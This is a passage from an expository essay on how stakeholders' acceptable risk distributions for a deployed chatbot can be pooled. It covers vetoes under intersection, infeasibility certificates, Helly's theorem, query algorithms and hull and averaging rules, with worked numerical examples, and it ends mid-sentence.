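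The drawback of requiring every stakeholder's approval is that each one has a veto, so a million customers can't outvote one regulator. Choo and colleagues argue that many high-stakes deployments already work this way, because failing a single critical check is enough to block a release. A veto seems right for legal requirements and for people who could be seriously hurt. It is harder to defend if anyone can join the list of stakeholders, since a competitor could then block the product. The rule avoids arguments about how much weight each stakeholder deserves, but it makes the choice of who counts as a stakeholder more important.

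A veto also rewards people who exaggerate. In an example from *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, a developer has two versions of a chatbot. The cautious version responds harmfully to 0.1% of risky prompts and refuses 15% of harmless requests. The permissive version has rates of 0.9% and 3%. A safety team allows a harm rate of up to 0.5% and a customer allows a refusal rate of up to 10%, so each version exceeds one limit. If the developer sends a share λ of conversations to the cautious version, the harm rate is 0.9 − 0.8λ percent and the refusal rate is 3 + 12λ percent. The safety team accepts any share of at least 50%, and the customer accepts any up to 7/12, or about 58%.

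Suppose the customer claims to need a refusal rate of 9%. Only a share of 50% then satisfies both parties, and it gives the customer the lowest refusal rate that the safety team would tolerate. The safety team could instead claim a limit of 0.44%, which would require a share of at least 57.5%. If both exaggerate, no share satisfies both claims, even though their real requirements are compatible.

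How tempted stakeholders are to exaggerate depends on what happens when no risk distribution is acceptable to all of them. A customer who badly needs the product will be careful not to block it. A regulator who has to cite a law for each limit has less room to exaggerate. Choo and colleagues don't model strategic answers, so their results assume that stakeholders are honest.

### Two kinds of empty consensus

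Honest stakeholders can also set requirements that leave nothing to deploy. In the simplest example from Choo and colleagues, one stakeholder wants option 1 at least 60% of the time and another wants option 2 at least 60% of the time. No distribution satisfies both, because the demands add up to at least 120%. The editors of a news app would face the same conflict if one wanted at least 60% local news and another wanted at least 60% sport. Since better engineering can't satisfy both editors, one has to give way or they have to change the list of outcomes, perhaps by counting local sport as both.

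Safety requirements rarely conflict in this way. The regulator, the customer and the hospital all accept (1, 0, 0), the chatbot that always helps. If every stakeholder accepts a perfectly helpful and harmless system, the intersection contains at least that point, however strict the limits are. But the intersection may not contain any system that someone can actually build. A group that checks only whether the acceptable sets overlap will then believe its specification is usable, even though every available system fails it.

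In the example of the two chatbot versions, suppose a regulator joins the safety team and the customer, and caps harmful replies at 0.3%. At least 75% of conversations must then go to the cautious version, but the customer accepts at most 58%. All three would accept a perfect chatbot, but no mixture of the two existing versions is acceptable to all of them. The group therefore has to intersect the acceptable sets not only with each other but also with the set of achievable distributions.

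Building a better version may end this second kind of failure. Choo and colleagues say that a proof of it should lead developers to change the menu, for example by adding mitigations or safer operating modes, because more searching won't find a compromise. Such a proof doesn't settle what to deploy in the meantime.

### Proving that nothing satisfies everyone

A developer who reports that no deployment is acceptable may not have searched thoroughly enough. If the requirements are linear, the developer can back up the report with a *certificate*, a short list of numbers that anyone can check with a calculator.

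Write stakeholder *i*'s requirement as an upper limit *b*ᵢ on an expected loss, and let *a*ᵢⱼ be the loss that this stakeholder assigns to outcome *j*. No distribution satisfies everyone exactly when there are weights *y*ᵢ ≥ 0 such that

Σᵢ *y*ᵢ*a*ᵢⱼ > Σᵢ *y*ᵢ*b*ᵢ for every outcome *j*.

The left side is the weighted loss of a single outcome, and the right side is the weighted limit. If every outcome's weighted loss exceeds the weighted limit, so does every distribution's, because a distribution's weighted loss is an average over outcomes. Every distribution therefore breaks at least one stakeholder's limit. The converse, that such weights exist whenever the intersection is empty, follows from the duality theorem of linear programming. Linear programming finds the best point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities, and when no point satisfies them all, the software can usually return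 the weights too.

In a small example from Miranda and colleagues, the weights have a financial meaning. One expert gives the first of two outcomes a probability of at most 0.5, and another gives the second at most 0.3. In their theory, an upper probability is a price at which somebody would sell a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs. A group that adopted both bounds would sell the two bets for a total of 0.8 and be certain to pay out 1. Statisticians therefore say that an empty intersection "incurs sure loss". The certificate here gives the two bets equal weights. If the sets are requirements, nobody loses money, and the 0.2 shortfall is the probability that the two limits don't let the group assign to either outcome.

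The same test works for a menu of existing systems if the systems replace the outcomes and *a*ᵢⱼ is the loss of system *j*. For the two chatbots, suppose the harm rate has a weight of 15 and the refusal rate a weight of 1, with both rates in percent. The cautious version scores 15 × 0.1 + 15 = 16.5, and the permissive version scores 15 × 0.9 + 3 = 16.5, so every mixture of them also scores 16.5. A chatbot that met both the regulator's and the customer's limits would score at most 15 × 0.3 + 10 = 14.5, so no mixture meets both limits.

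This also gives the engineers a minimum target, since a new version can't help unless it scores 14.5 or less. A version with a harm rate of 0.5% and a refusal rate of 8% scores 15.5, so it wouldn't help. A version with rates of 0.2% and 11% scores 14. It still breaks the customer's limit by itself, but sending 13% of conversations to the permissive version brings the combined rates to about 0.29% and 9.96%, which everyone accepts.

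### Finding the stakeholders who conflict

The safety team has a weight of zero in this certificate, so it plays no part in the conflict. Helly's theorem limits how many stakeholders such a certificate needs. *Voting in Agreeable Societies* (Berg, Norine and colleagues, 2008) applies the theorem to voters who each approve a convex set of political positions. In *d* dimensions, if every group of *d* + 1 voters shares an approved position, then all the voters share one. The simplex for *m* outcomes has *m* − 1 dimensions, so if no distribution satisfies everyone, some group of at most *m* stakeholders already conflicts.

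Berg and colleagues give a short proof for one dimension, where each voter approves an interval. If every pair of intervals overlaps, the largest left endpoint can't exceed the smallest right endpoint, so every interval contains both points. The developer's choice between two chatbots is one-dimensional because only the share λ varies. The largest left endpoint is the regulator's 75%, and the smallest right endpoint is the customer's 58%, so these two conflict even without the other stakeholders.

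With more options, a conflict may not show up in pairs. If three stakeholders each want a different one of three options at least 40% of the time, any two can agree but all three can't. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* has an example with four options, whose probabilities are *x*₁ to *x*₄. The four stakeholders require

- *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 0.6
- *x*₁ + *x*₃ ≥ 0.6
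- *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≥ 0.6
- *x*₄ ≥ 0.3.

Half the sum of the first three lines gives *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≥ 0.9, which leaves at most 0.1 for *x*₄. Yet any three stakeholders can agree. For example, (0.7, 0, 0, 0.3) meets every requirement except the third. Checking the stakeholders three at a time would never reveal the conflict, so Helly's limit of *m* can't be lowered in general.

Teh and Goldberg, who wrote that paper, also describe a simple way to find a conflicting group. The developer removes each stakeholder in turn and uses a linear program to check whether the rest still conflict, putting the stakeholder back only if they don't. After at most one check per stakeholder, everyone who remains is necessary for the conflict, and by Helly's theorem there are at most *m* of them. If the developer can only mix *k* existing versions, the group has at most *k* members, however many outcomes there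 are. A company with three versions and a thousand customers would therefore need to negotiate with at most three customers.

The group is not a list of who is to blame for the conflict. If two regulators have the same 0.3% cap, the procedure drops whichever it tries first and names the other. Even after the named group settles its differences, the members of another group may still conflict with each other.

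All of this depends on convexity. Suppose one person accepts refusal rates of 0% or 50%, another accepts 50% or 100%, and a third accepts 0% or 100%. There are only two outcomes, and every pair can agree on a rate, but no rate suits all three. When stakeholders' requirements exclude mixtures, there may be no small conflicting group and no certificate made of weights.

### Finding an acceptable lottery from yes-or-no answers

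In practice, the group may not know every stakeholder's limits, because a customer may keep its test data private or a safety team may find its standard hard to put into numbers. Choo and colleagues therefore assume that a developer can learn about these limits only by proposing a lottery over *m* options, such as model versions, and asking a stakeholder whether it is acceptable. Each of the *n* stakeholders privately gives every option a score between 0 and 1 and accepts a lottery if its average score reaches a private threshold, which could be the score of the system already in use. The developer must find a lottery that everyone accepts or establish that none exists. Every lottery over existing versions is achievable, so a finding that no lottery is acceptable to everyone covers both kinds of empty consensus.

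Their worked example has three options and three stakeholders.

| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Threshold | Lottery (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No single option is acceptable to every stakeholder. Option 2 comes closest, because only stakeholder 3 rejects it. No mixture of two options works either. Stakeholder 3 accepts only mixtures that include option 3, but stakeholder 2 rejects every mixture of options 1 and 3, and any mixture of options 2 and 3 puts stakeholder 1's average below 0.6. The lottery in the last column, which uses all three options, meets every stakeholder's threshold.

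The basic tool is a procedure that learns one stakeholder's halfspace:

1. Ask about each option by itself. If the stakeholder accepts all of them or rejects all of them, the same answer holds for every lottery, and the procedure stops.
2. Otherwise, choose a rejected option and mix it with each accepted option in turn. As the accepted option's share grows, the average score rises steadily, so the answer changes from no to yes exactly once. Find this turning point by repeatedly halving the range.
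3. Choose an accepted option that scores above the threshold, and find its turning points with the other rejected options. If there is no such option, the stakeholder accepts exactly the mixtures of accepted options.
4. Compute the boundary, which the *m* − 1 turning points determine.

Stakeholder 2, for example, accepts only option 2 on its own. The stakeholder accepts a mix of options 1 and 2 if option 2's share is at least 62.5%, and a mix of options 2 and 3 if option 2's share is at least 40%. The boundary is the line through (0.375, 0.625, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), so the stakeholder accepts a lottery exactly when 1.6*x*₂ + 0.6*x*₃ ≥ 1. The developer has learned the acceptable set, but not the scores or the threshold.

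The halving would never end if turning points could be arbitrary real numbers. Choo and colleagues therefore assume that all scores and thresholds are multiples of some ε. Each turning point is then a fraction with a denominator of at most 1/ε, and two different fractions of this kind are at least ε² apart. Once the range is narrower than ε², it contains only one candidate. In the example ε is 0.1, so eight questions are enough for each turning point, and finding a stakeholder's halfspace takes 3 + 2 × 8 = 19 questions. In general, the number of questions is on the order of *m* log(1/ε).

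Rounding matters more when limits are small. If stakeholders answer according to rounded scores and thresholds, each off by at most ε, a lottery they accept can violate a true threshold by up to 2ε. With ε = 0.01, a regulator with a 2% limit on harm might approve a system with a harm rate of 4%. With ε = 0.0001, the harm rate could be at most 2.02%, and each search takes only about twice as many questions, so there is little reason to choose a coarse grid.

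### How many questions it takes

The developer could learn all *n* halfspaces and then solve a linear program, which takes 57 questions in the example. The deterministic algorithm of Choo and colleagues instead learns halfspaces only as needed. It proposes the lottery that satisfies every stakeholder whose halfspace it has learned and that gives as much probability as possible to option 1, then to option 2, and so on. It asks the other stakeholders about this lottery until one rejects it, then learns that stakeholder's halfspace and proposes a new lottery.

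In the example, the first proposal is option 1 alone, which stakeholder 1 accepts but stakeholder 2 doesn't. The second, (0.375, 0.625, 0), satisfies stakeholders 1 and 2 but not stakeholder 3. The third, approximately (0.297, 0.578, 0.125), is acceptable to everyone. The algorithm reaches it after 43 questions, without locating stakeholder 1's boundary. However, this lottery only just meets the thresholds of stakeholders 2 and 3, so a small error in measuring any of the options could make it unacceptable. The lottery in the table leaves a margin for everyone and would probably be better to deploy.

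In the worst case, the algorithm learns every stakeholder's halfspace and needs on the order of *n*² + *nm* log(1/ε) questions. The *n*² term comes from asking every remaining stakeholder about each new proposal. This is no better than learning all the halfspaces at the start, so the algorithm saves questions only when a few stakeholders are much harder to satisfy than the rest.

Choo and colleagues' randomized algorithm suits a large number of stakeholders and a short menu. In each round, it draws a sample of 16(*m* − 1)² names, learns the halfspaces of the people in it, finds a lottery that they all accept and puts it to everyone. Anybody who rejects the lottery becomes twice as likely to be drawn, relative to the others. This works because a small group of at most *m* stakeholders is enough to determine the answer, and every failed proposal has at least one opponent in that group. Its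 members' chances of being drawn therefore grow quickly until the sample contains all of them. The algorithm never returns a wrong answer, and chance affects only the number of questions. On average, this number is of the order of

*nm* log *n* + min(*n*, *m*³ log *n*) × *m* log(1/ε).

With three options and a million stakeholders, the constants in the proof bound the average number of rounds at about 95. The algorithm would learn at most about 6,000 halfspaces instead of a million, but it may put a proposal to all million stakeholders in every round. That is realistic if each "stakeholder" is an automated test, but not if each is a person who has to read a report.

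An algorithm must query every stakeholder at least once before it can return a lottery as acceptable to all, because a stakeholder who hasn't been queried might reject everything. Greater precision also requires more questions in the worst case. Suppose *m* stakeholders each demand a minimum share of a different option, and the minimums add up to exactly 100%. Only one lottery is then acceptable, and an algorithm that gets one yes or no at a time has to distinguish it from all the others on the grid. Choo and colleagues prove from these two facts that, if *n* is at least *m*, any algorithm that is always correct needs at least on the order of (*n* − *m*) + (*m* − 1) log(1/ε) questions in the worst case. Even a single stakeholder can require *m* questions, since that person may accept only one option and the developer may try it last.

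Good guesses can reduce the number of questions without making the result less reliable. A developer who knows from earlier reviews which stakeholders are hard to please can ask them first. The deterministic algorithm then needs on the order of (*n* + *m* log(1/ε)) × *R* questions, where *R* is the number of stakeholders whose halfspaces it learns. A developer can also start with a promising lottery. In the example, three questions would have been enough if the developer had started with (0.25, 0.60, 0.15). If the guess fails, each turning-point search can still start from it and move away in steps that double in size. A bad guess at the lottery increases the number of questions needed to learn a halfspace by at most a constant factor.

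Human reviewers may answer the same question differently on different days. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* shows that the developer can handle random errors by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. The deterministic algorithm asks at most 63 questions for three stakeholders with three options and ε = 0.1. If a tenth of the answers are wrong at random, asking each question 28 times keeps the chance of any wrong majority below 1%, but raises the maximum to 1,764 questions. Repetition doesn't help if a reviewer misunderstands the proposal in the same way every time.

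The method also assumes that each stakeholder has a single linear requirement. Someone with an F-N line has many, and the developer can't tell from a plain "no" which one a proposal violates. The developer can enter each requirement as a separate stakeholder, but only if the person is willing to judge proposals against each one separately.

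## Allowing every mixture of acceptable distributions

Intersection can leave a group with nothing to deploy. The *hull rule* errs in the other direction. It takes every distribution that at least one stakeholder accepts, adds all mixtures of these, and returns

*F*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ) = conv(*A*₁ ∪ … ∪ *A*ₙ).

If each *A*ᵢ is convex, the result consists of the distributions λ₁*p*₁ + … + λₙ*p*ₙ, where stakeholder *i* accepts *p*ᵢ and the weights are nonnegative and add up to one. A developer could produce any of them by picking stakeholder *i* with probability λᵢ and deploying a system with risk distribution *p*ᵢ. Every stakeholder might reject the overall distribution.

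That makes the rule look indefensible for requirements. It has serious philosophical support for opinions, but the argument depends on a feature of opinions that requirements lack.

### Suspending judgement between opinions

The philosopher Isaac Levi asked what people who disagree should take for granted when they start to investigate together. In *Consensus as shared agreement and outcome of inquiry* (2012), he distinguishes the agreement participants share at the start from the agreement they may reach at the end. If two doctors disagree about whether a drug works, they can keep the beliefs they share and run a trial, assuming neither answer at the start because that would beg the question.

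Stewart and Ojea Quintana develop this into a pooling rule in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*. They start with people who each have a single distribution, and suggest the convex hull of the union of the sets as the natural extension to people who have sets. For Levi, suspending judgement among several distributions means continuing to treat each as permissible in reasoning and decisions. Averaging them would instead commit the group to one new opinion that no experiment supports, which Levi compared to settling a disagreement by voting or bargaining. He also denied that refusing to name one number is a sign of confusion, since it can result from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't warrant one (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

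This explains why the pooled set should contain every member's opinion, but not why it should contain the mixtures. Levi argued that mixtures have "all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict", so an open-minded group shouldn't exclude them in advance. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, gives a related reason. If an urn of 100 balls contains either 30 or 31 blue ones, somebody may have tossed a coin to decide which, which would make the probability of drawing a blue one 30.5%.

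The best argument for the resulting range of probabilities comes from betting. Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, imagine two equally competent forecasters who give rain probabilities of 0.40 and 0.55. Both would pay up to 40 cents for a ticket that returns €1 if it rains, and both would sell one for 55 cents or more, but they disagree about prices in between. If they act only where they agree, their highest buying price and lowest selling price match the lower and upper probabilities of the hull. If they adopted the average, 0.475, they would pay 45 cents for a ticket that the first forecaster thinks is worth 40. The range also preserves what they agree on, for example that rain is more likely than an event with a probability of 0.3.

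Robert Nau objected that a union of opinions can only grow as more people join, whereas we would hope to learn something by asking more experts. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that a group should reduce its uncertainty by gathering evidence, and that combining opinions does not in itself provide any. Their reply seems right if the aim is a neutral starting point. A manager who has to decide without further inquiry has more reason to share Nau's objection.

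The hull can also be too narrow. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, describes two members of a central bank committee who consider whether a rise in interest rates would do only limited damage. Laura, a labour economist, gives this a probability of 90% for the labour market and 10% for real estate. Ray, a real estate specialist, gives 10% and 90%. Both give 9% for limited damage to both sectors, so every mixture in the hull does too. But if each of them is right about their own field, the probability of limited damage to both is at least 80%. Hill calls the agreement on 9% spurious because it results from two opposite disagreements. The hull is usually the cautious way to pool beliefs, but here it excludes the values that the committee has most reason to take seriously.

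### From open questions to permissions

Levi's group keeps a distribution in the set so that later inquiry can remove it. In a specification, keeping a distribution means that a developer may deploy it, and no later experiment will show that allowing a 40% harm rate was wrong. The developer can therefore impose a mixture that looks like a possible settlement of a dispute without asking anyone.

The hull for the regulator, who accepts constant refusal, and the customer, who accepts constant harm, contains every distribution. Ordinary stakeholders can produce this result. The hull is the whole simplex whenever each outcome has at least one stakeholder who would accept it with certainty. Stakeholders accept an outcome with certainty if they set no upper limit on it and no minimum for any other outcome.

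More generally, the highest average loss in the hull is the highest that any one stakeholder's set allows, because a mixture can't have a higher average than the worst of its parts. The hull therefore limits average loss only if every stakeholder's set does, and its limit is the loosest of theirs. Under intersection, a limit from one stakeholder is enough to bind the group. If any stakeholder has no requirements, the hull is the whole simplex.

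The damage is smaller if all stakeholders limit the same outcome. Suppose one regulator caps the probability of harm at 1% and another at 5%. The first set lies inside the second, so the hull is simply the second set and the pooled limit is 5%. Every distribution in the hull is therefore acceptable to at least one regulator. But the stricter regulator can't affect the result unless it raises its limit above 5%. Lowering its limit from 1% to 0.1% would change nothing.

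A customer could prevent the hull from filling the simplex by adding a 5% cap on harm to the 10% cap on refusals. The hull with the regulator's set then has a corner at 10% refusals and 5% harm and another at 98% refusals and 2% harm. Along the line between them, the highest permitted harm rate falls slowly as refusals rise, reaching about 3.6% at 50% refusals. The hull allows a chatbot with those rates, even though the regulator rejects it as too harmful and the customer rejects it because it refuses too much.

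### Sensitivity to outliers

Two people can make the hull almost useless even if everyone else agrees. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (Marchetti and Antonucci, 2018) considers a group in which one source gives an event a tiny probability ε, another gives it 1 − ε, and all the others give it the same value in between. If 98 engineers put the probability of a serious fault at 1%, one puts it at 0.1% and one at 99.9%, the hull runs from 0.1% to 99.9%, just as it would without the 98. Marchetti and Antonucci leave open how far such caution is worthwhile.

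The number of people who support an opinion often seems to matter. *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs* gives the example of a robot whose sources are equally credible, and nearly all of them advise it to move a spaceship out of the way of an asteroid. It would be strange for the robot to treat the question as undecided. Elkin and Wheeler, who favour sets of opinions, also think that if nine of ten equally competent people agree, the tenth may have good reason to join them. Stewart and Ojea Quintana would say that a group which doubts one member's judgement should treat that member's opinion as evidence of limited quality rather than look for common ground. That is reasonable, but the difficult decision then becomes who belongs to the group.

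The hull also gives the most influence to people with the vaguest opinions. Lyon proposes giving them the least. Each person states a range and a best guess, and the guess gets a weight proportional to one minus the width of the range. A guess with a range of 75% to 85% gets a weight of 0.9, while one with a range of 10% to 90% gets 0.2. Lyon reports support for this method from an experiment in which 350 people answered 30 questions about future events.

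For requirements, the width of a set is weak evidence of how carefully its owner has thought. A customer may study refusals carefully and accept any rate of them because they don't matter in that business, so Lyon's reason for giving wide ranges less weight doesn't apply. But the problem of outliers gets worse. If 999 stakeholders cap harm at 1% and one caps it at 50%, the hull allows 50%. The lenient stakeholder might be the developer, who gains from a weak specification. Under intersection, a single strict outlier can block a useful product, which is also a serious problem, but nobody is exposed to a risk they rejected.

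### Decisions under a convex set

A common rule for acting on a set of opinions is Levi's *E-admissibility*, under which an action is admissible if at least one distribution in the set gives it the highest expected utility. Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, object that adding mixtures makes a group needlessly indecisive. In their example, action 3 is best under one opinion (with an expected utility of 4.38, against 3.56 for action 2), and action 1 is best under the other (3.13, against 2.94 for action 2). Action 2 is best under an even mixture of the two, so including every mixture makes all three actions admissible, even though action 2 is not best under either opinion.

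That third action may be what the group needs. For example, a security team might have one day to find a flaw that is either in a chatbot's filter or in the model behind it. One engineer is 90% sure it is in the filter, and another is 90% sure it is in the model. Searching the right place all day always finds the flaw, while splitting the day between the two places finds it 70% of the time wherever it is. Each engineer prefers to spend the whole day on the place they suspect, which they give a 90% chance of success. Under an even mixture of their opinions, searching one place has only a 50% chance of success, so splitting the day is best. A manager who can't tell which engineer is right would be sensible to split the day, but E-admissibility permits this only if the set includes mixtures.

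As Stewart and Ojea Quintana point out, some decision rules give the same result for a set and its convex hull. One example is a rule that uses only the worst expected loss, because a mixture's expected loss is never higher than that of its worst component. The same is true of a verifier that checks whether a belief set lies inside a convex acceptable set. If every opinion about the chatbot's behaviour lies inside the acceptable set, so does every mixture of those opinions, so adding the mixtures can't turn a pass into a fail.

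The result can change when a requirement excludes some mixtures of the distributions it accepts. For example, the stakeholder who limits expected shortfall to 5 accepts a guaranteed loss of 5 and a 1% chance of losing 50, but not a coin toss between them. If a supplier has delivered a system with one of these two distributions and the developer doesn't know which, each distribution passes but the set of all their mixtures fails.

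### How mixing creates dependence

Two events are *independent* if the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities, so learning whether one happens doesn't change the probability of the other. Two events that are independent under each of two distributions usually aren't independent under a mixture of them. Elkin and Wheeler's two forecasters also have opinions about a biased coin.

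| | Rain | Heads | Rain and heads | Product of the first two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecaster 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Even mixture | 0.475 | 0.40 | 0.205 | 0.19 |

Both forecasters think the coin has nothing to do with the weather. But under the mixture, seeing heads raises the probability of rain from 47.5% to about 51%, so the pair should be willing to pay to see the coin before forecasting the weather. Elkin and Wheeler find this absurd and conclude that a group should be free to use the two original opinions without any mixtures.

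Cano and colleagues explain that the dependence arises because mixing chooses one person's opinions as a package. Heads is then a sign that Forecaster 2 is right, and since Forecaster 2 also expects more rain, heads becomes evidence of rain. This makes no sense if being right about the coin has nothing to do with being right about the weather, but sometimes two events do share an unknown cause. Elkin and Wheeler describe two urns with the same contents, either 99 red balls and one white or 99 white and one red. Two people who discover that they disagree about the contents should learn a great deal about the second urn from a ball drawn from the first.

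Kyburg and Pittarelli try to show that the dependence also costs money. In their example, a coin's probability of landing heads is between 0.1 and 0.5. An even mixture of the two extremes gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.13, whereas multiplying the single-toss probabilities gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They construct a pair of bets that are fair at the mixture's odds but lose money on average if the coin's true bias is between the extremes. The expected loss is zero at 0.1 and 0.5, and greatest at 0.3, where it is $10. The loss therefore comes from giving no weight to the biases in between, which is a mistake, but a different one from treating the first toss as evidence about the second.

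Other averages don't solve the problem in general. In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, Pennock and Wellman (2013) prove that, under fairly mild conditions, no rule that returns a single distribution can always preserve the pattern of dependence on which all members agree. The hull does preserve something weaker, the range of probabilities for rain. That range stays at 0.40 to 0.55 after someone sees the coin, even though most of the distributions inside the hull change.

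When a developer mixes systems rather than opinions, the resulting dependence is a real property of the service. Suppose version A of a chatbot has a filter and a human reviewer that each miss 1% of harmful replies, independently. In version B, each misses 10%, also independently. If the versions handle equal traffic and produce harmful replies equally often, each safeguard misses 5.5% overall. An auditor who multiplies these rates would expect about 0.3% of harmful replies to get past both. The true figure is about 0.5%, because both safeguards are weak in the same version. A stakeholder who insists on independent safeguards could accept A and B but reject this service, yet the hull would still include it.

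### Leaving out the mixtures, or adding more

The *plain union* keeps the distributions that at least one stakeholder accepts and adds no mixtures. The *box* admits every distribution that gives each outcome a probability between the lowest and highest that any stakeholder allows for it. Marchetti and Antonucci call the box the shadow of the original set. The intersection lies inside the union, the union inside the hull, and the hull inside the box. The table compares these sets for the regulator, who caps harm at 2%, and the careful customer, who caps refusals at 10% and harm at 5%.

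| Helpful, refused, harmful | Intersection | Union | Hull | Box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| (0.87, 0.08, 0.05) | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| (0.47, 0.50, 0.03) | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |

The union avoids the hull's strangest results, since every system in it is acceptable to at least one stakeholder. It also preserves independence if every distribution in every stakeholder's set is independent. Two countries could sensibly choose the union if they trusted each other's safety authorities and agreed that approval by either was enough. But the developer can still pick the more lenient authority every time, and the union of the original regulator's and customer's sets still contains the chatbot that always does harm. The union also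 isn't always convex, so a developer with two approved versions can't assume that splitting traffic between them is acceptable.

The box is attractive because it needs only two numbers per outcome, but it discards the relations between outcomes, so it can loosen a specification even when there is only one stakeholder. The hospital allows an average loss of at most 1.5, counting 5 for a refusal and 100 for a harmful reply. Taken separately, the refusal rate can be as high as 30% and the harm rate as high as 1.5%, so the box includes (0.7, 0.285, 0.015). That distribution has an average loss of about 2.9, nearly twice the hospital's limit. The hull rule would have left the hospital's requirement unchanged, because the hull of a single convex set is the set itself.

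### When stakeholders would toss a coin

Cano and colleagues describe an experiment in which mixtures belong in the set. One urn contains 99 red balls and one black, and another contains one red and 99 black. If a ball comes from one of these urns and nobody knows which, the probability of red is either 99% or 1%. If somebody chooses the urn by a lottery with unknown odds, the probability could be anything from 1% to 99%. The hull of several acceptable sets can be interpreted similarly, with a lottery deciding whose requirements apply.

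Stakeholders with equal claims might agree to such a lottery. Suppose two clinics share a chatbot. The first tolerates up to 15% refusals and 0.1% harm, and the second tolerates up to 5% refusals and 0.5% harm. A fair coin toss between a system at the first clinic's limits and one at the second's gives 10% refusals and 0.3% harm on average. Both clinics may find this a decent compromise, even though it exceeds the first clinic's harm limit and the second's refusal limit.

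Agreeing to the hull means agreeing to more than a fair coin toss, because the hull lets the developer choose the odds, including 100% in favour of the second clinic. If the first clinic is content with that, it should say that it accepts the second clinic's systems. If both clinics accept every lottery between their regimes, whatever the odds, their true acceptable sets each contain the whole hull, and so does the intersection. The hull rule adds something only if people consent to the procedure, whatever odds the developer chooses, while still objecting to some of its results. Groups that want a compromise with fixed odds need a weighted average instead.

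Such an agreement is easier to justify if the clinics disagree about convenience rather than serious harm. They could first intersect their limits on dangerous advice and then use the hull for everything else. One clinic's protection against a danger would then remain even if the other clinic were indifferent to it.

Taking a hull is much less controversial within one stakeholder's own set. If a customer's requirement is convex, a customer who has accepted four versions of a chatbot will also accept any division of traffic among them. The hull of the four outcome distributions then lies inside the customer's acceptable set, and the developer can use it without knowing that set's exact limits. If the developer has a list of approved systems from each stakeholder, it can intersect the hulls of these lists, and every distribution in the intersection will be acceptable to everyone. The intersection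 may be empty even if the true sets overlap, in which case the developer has to ask about more systems.

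## Weighted averages and rules between strict and permissive

Two clinics that share a chatbot might agree to toss a fair coin over whose limits apply, but not to let the developer choose the odds. A *weighted average* fixes the odds in advance. Somebody gives each stakeholder *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, with all the weights adding up to one, and the rule returns

*F*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ) = { *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ : *p*ᵢ in *A*ᵢ for every *i* }.

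The weighted average of the stakeholders' sets contains every weighted average of one distribution from each set. For two clinics with harm limits of 0.1% and 0.5%, equal weights give a limit of 0.3%. The average therefore excludes a chatbot at the 0.5% limit, which the convex hull of the two sets combined would allow.

The same arithmetic works for every linear quantity, including an average loss. Its highest value in the pooled set is the weighted average of its highest values in the separate sets, and its lowest value is the weighted average of its lowest values, because choosing a distribution from one set doesn't restrict the choice from another. Bronevich and Rozenberg, in SIPTA's *Proceedings of the 9th International Symposium on Imprecise Probability* (2015), give this formula for opinions and call it the mixture rule.

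A distribution that everyone accepts is its own average, so the pooled set contains the intersection. The pooled set also lies inside the hull, and it is empty only if some stakeholder rejects everything. But the rule needs convex sets. Suppose two customers want a product that either always answers or always refuses. Averaging one customer's "always answers" with the other's "always refuses" gives a chatbot that answers half the time, which both customers reject. In *Idempotent merging of Belief Functions*, Destercke and Dubois require a cautious rule for merging opinions to leave unchanged anything that two sources both report. Averaging can fail even this test if the sets aren't convex.

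### Stakeholders who set no limit

The regulator caps only harm, at 2%, and the customer caps only refusals, at 10%. The equal-weight average of their sets allows a harm rate of up to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 100% = 51% and a refusal rate of up to 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55%. It includes (0, 0.49, 0.51), a chatbot that never helps, refuses 49% of the time and does harm 51% of the time, because this is the average of (0, 0.98, 0.02), which the regulator accepts, and (0, 0, 1), which the customer accepts.

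If both stakeholders limit harm, one at 1% and the other at 5%, the average is 3%, which is a plausible compromise. But if a stakeholder sets no limit on a risk, averaging counts this as a limit of 100%. If the customer adds a 5% limit on harm, for example, the pooled limit falls from 51% to 3.5%. A group that wants to average should therefore get a number from every stakeholder for every serious risk.

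Averaging only the limits that people state makes the result depend on how they word their requirements. Suppose a regulator caps harm at 1% and a company demands that at least 95% of replies be helpful. Only the regulator has stated a limit on harm, so the average cap is 1%. But the company's demand already implies a harm rate of at most 5%. If the company writes that down too, the average cap rises to 3%, although the company accepts exactly the same chatbots as before.

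Bronevich and Rozenberg's weights represent each source's reliability. Nau (1999), in *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, finds the rationale for averaging bounds unclear even for opinions. When the bounds are requirements, a legislature or a contract would have to set the weights. Even with a small weight, a lenient stakeholder can raise the limit a lot. If everyone else caps harm at 1%, a stakeholder with a tenth of the weight raises the limit to 10.9% by setting no cap, but lowers it only to 0.9% by tolerating no harm.

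An average also hides disagreement, which Gajdos and Vergnaud consider a fault in rules for pooling opinions (*Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*). A 3% limit could come from two regulators who both want 3%, or from one who wants 1% and one who wants 5%. In the second case, the limit is too permissive for the regulator who wants 1%. A group that averages should also publish the separate limits.

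### Multiplying instead of adding

A *geometric average* multiplies probabilities. The pooled probability of outcome *j* is proportional to

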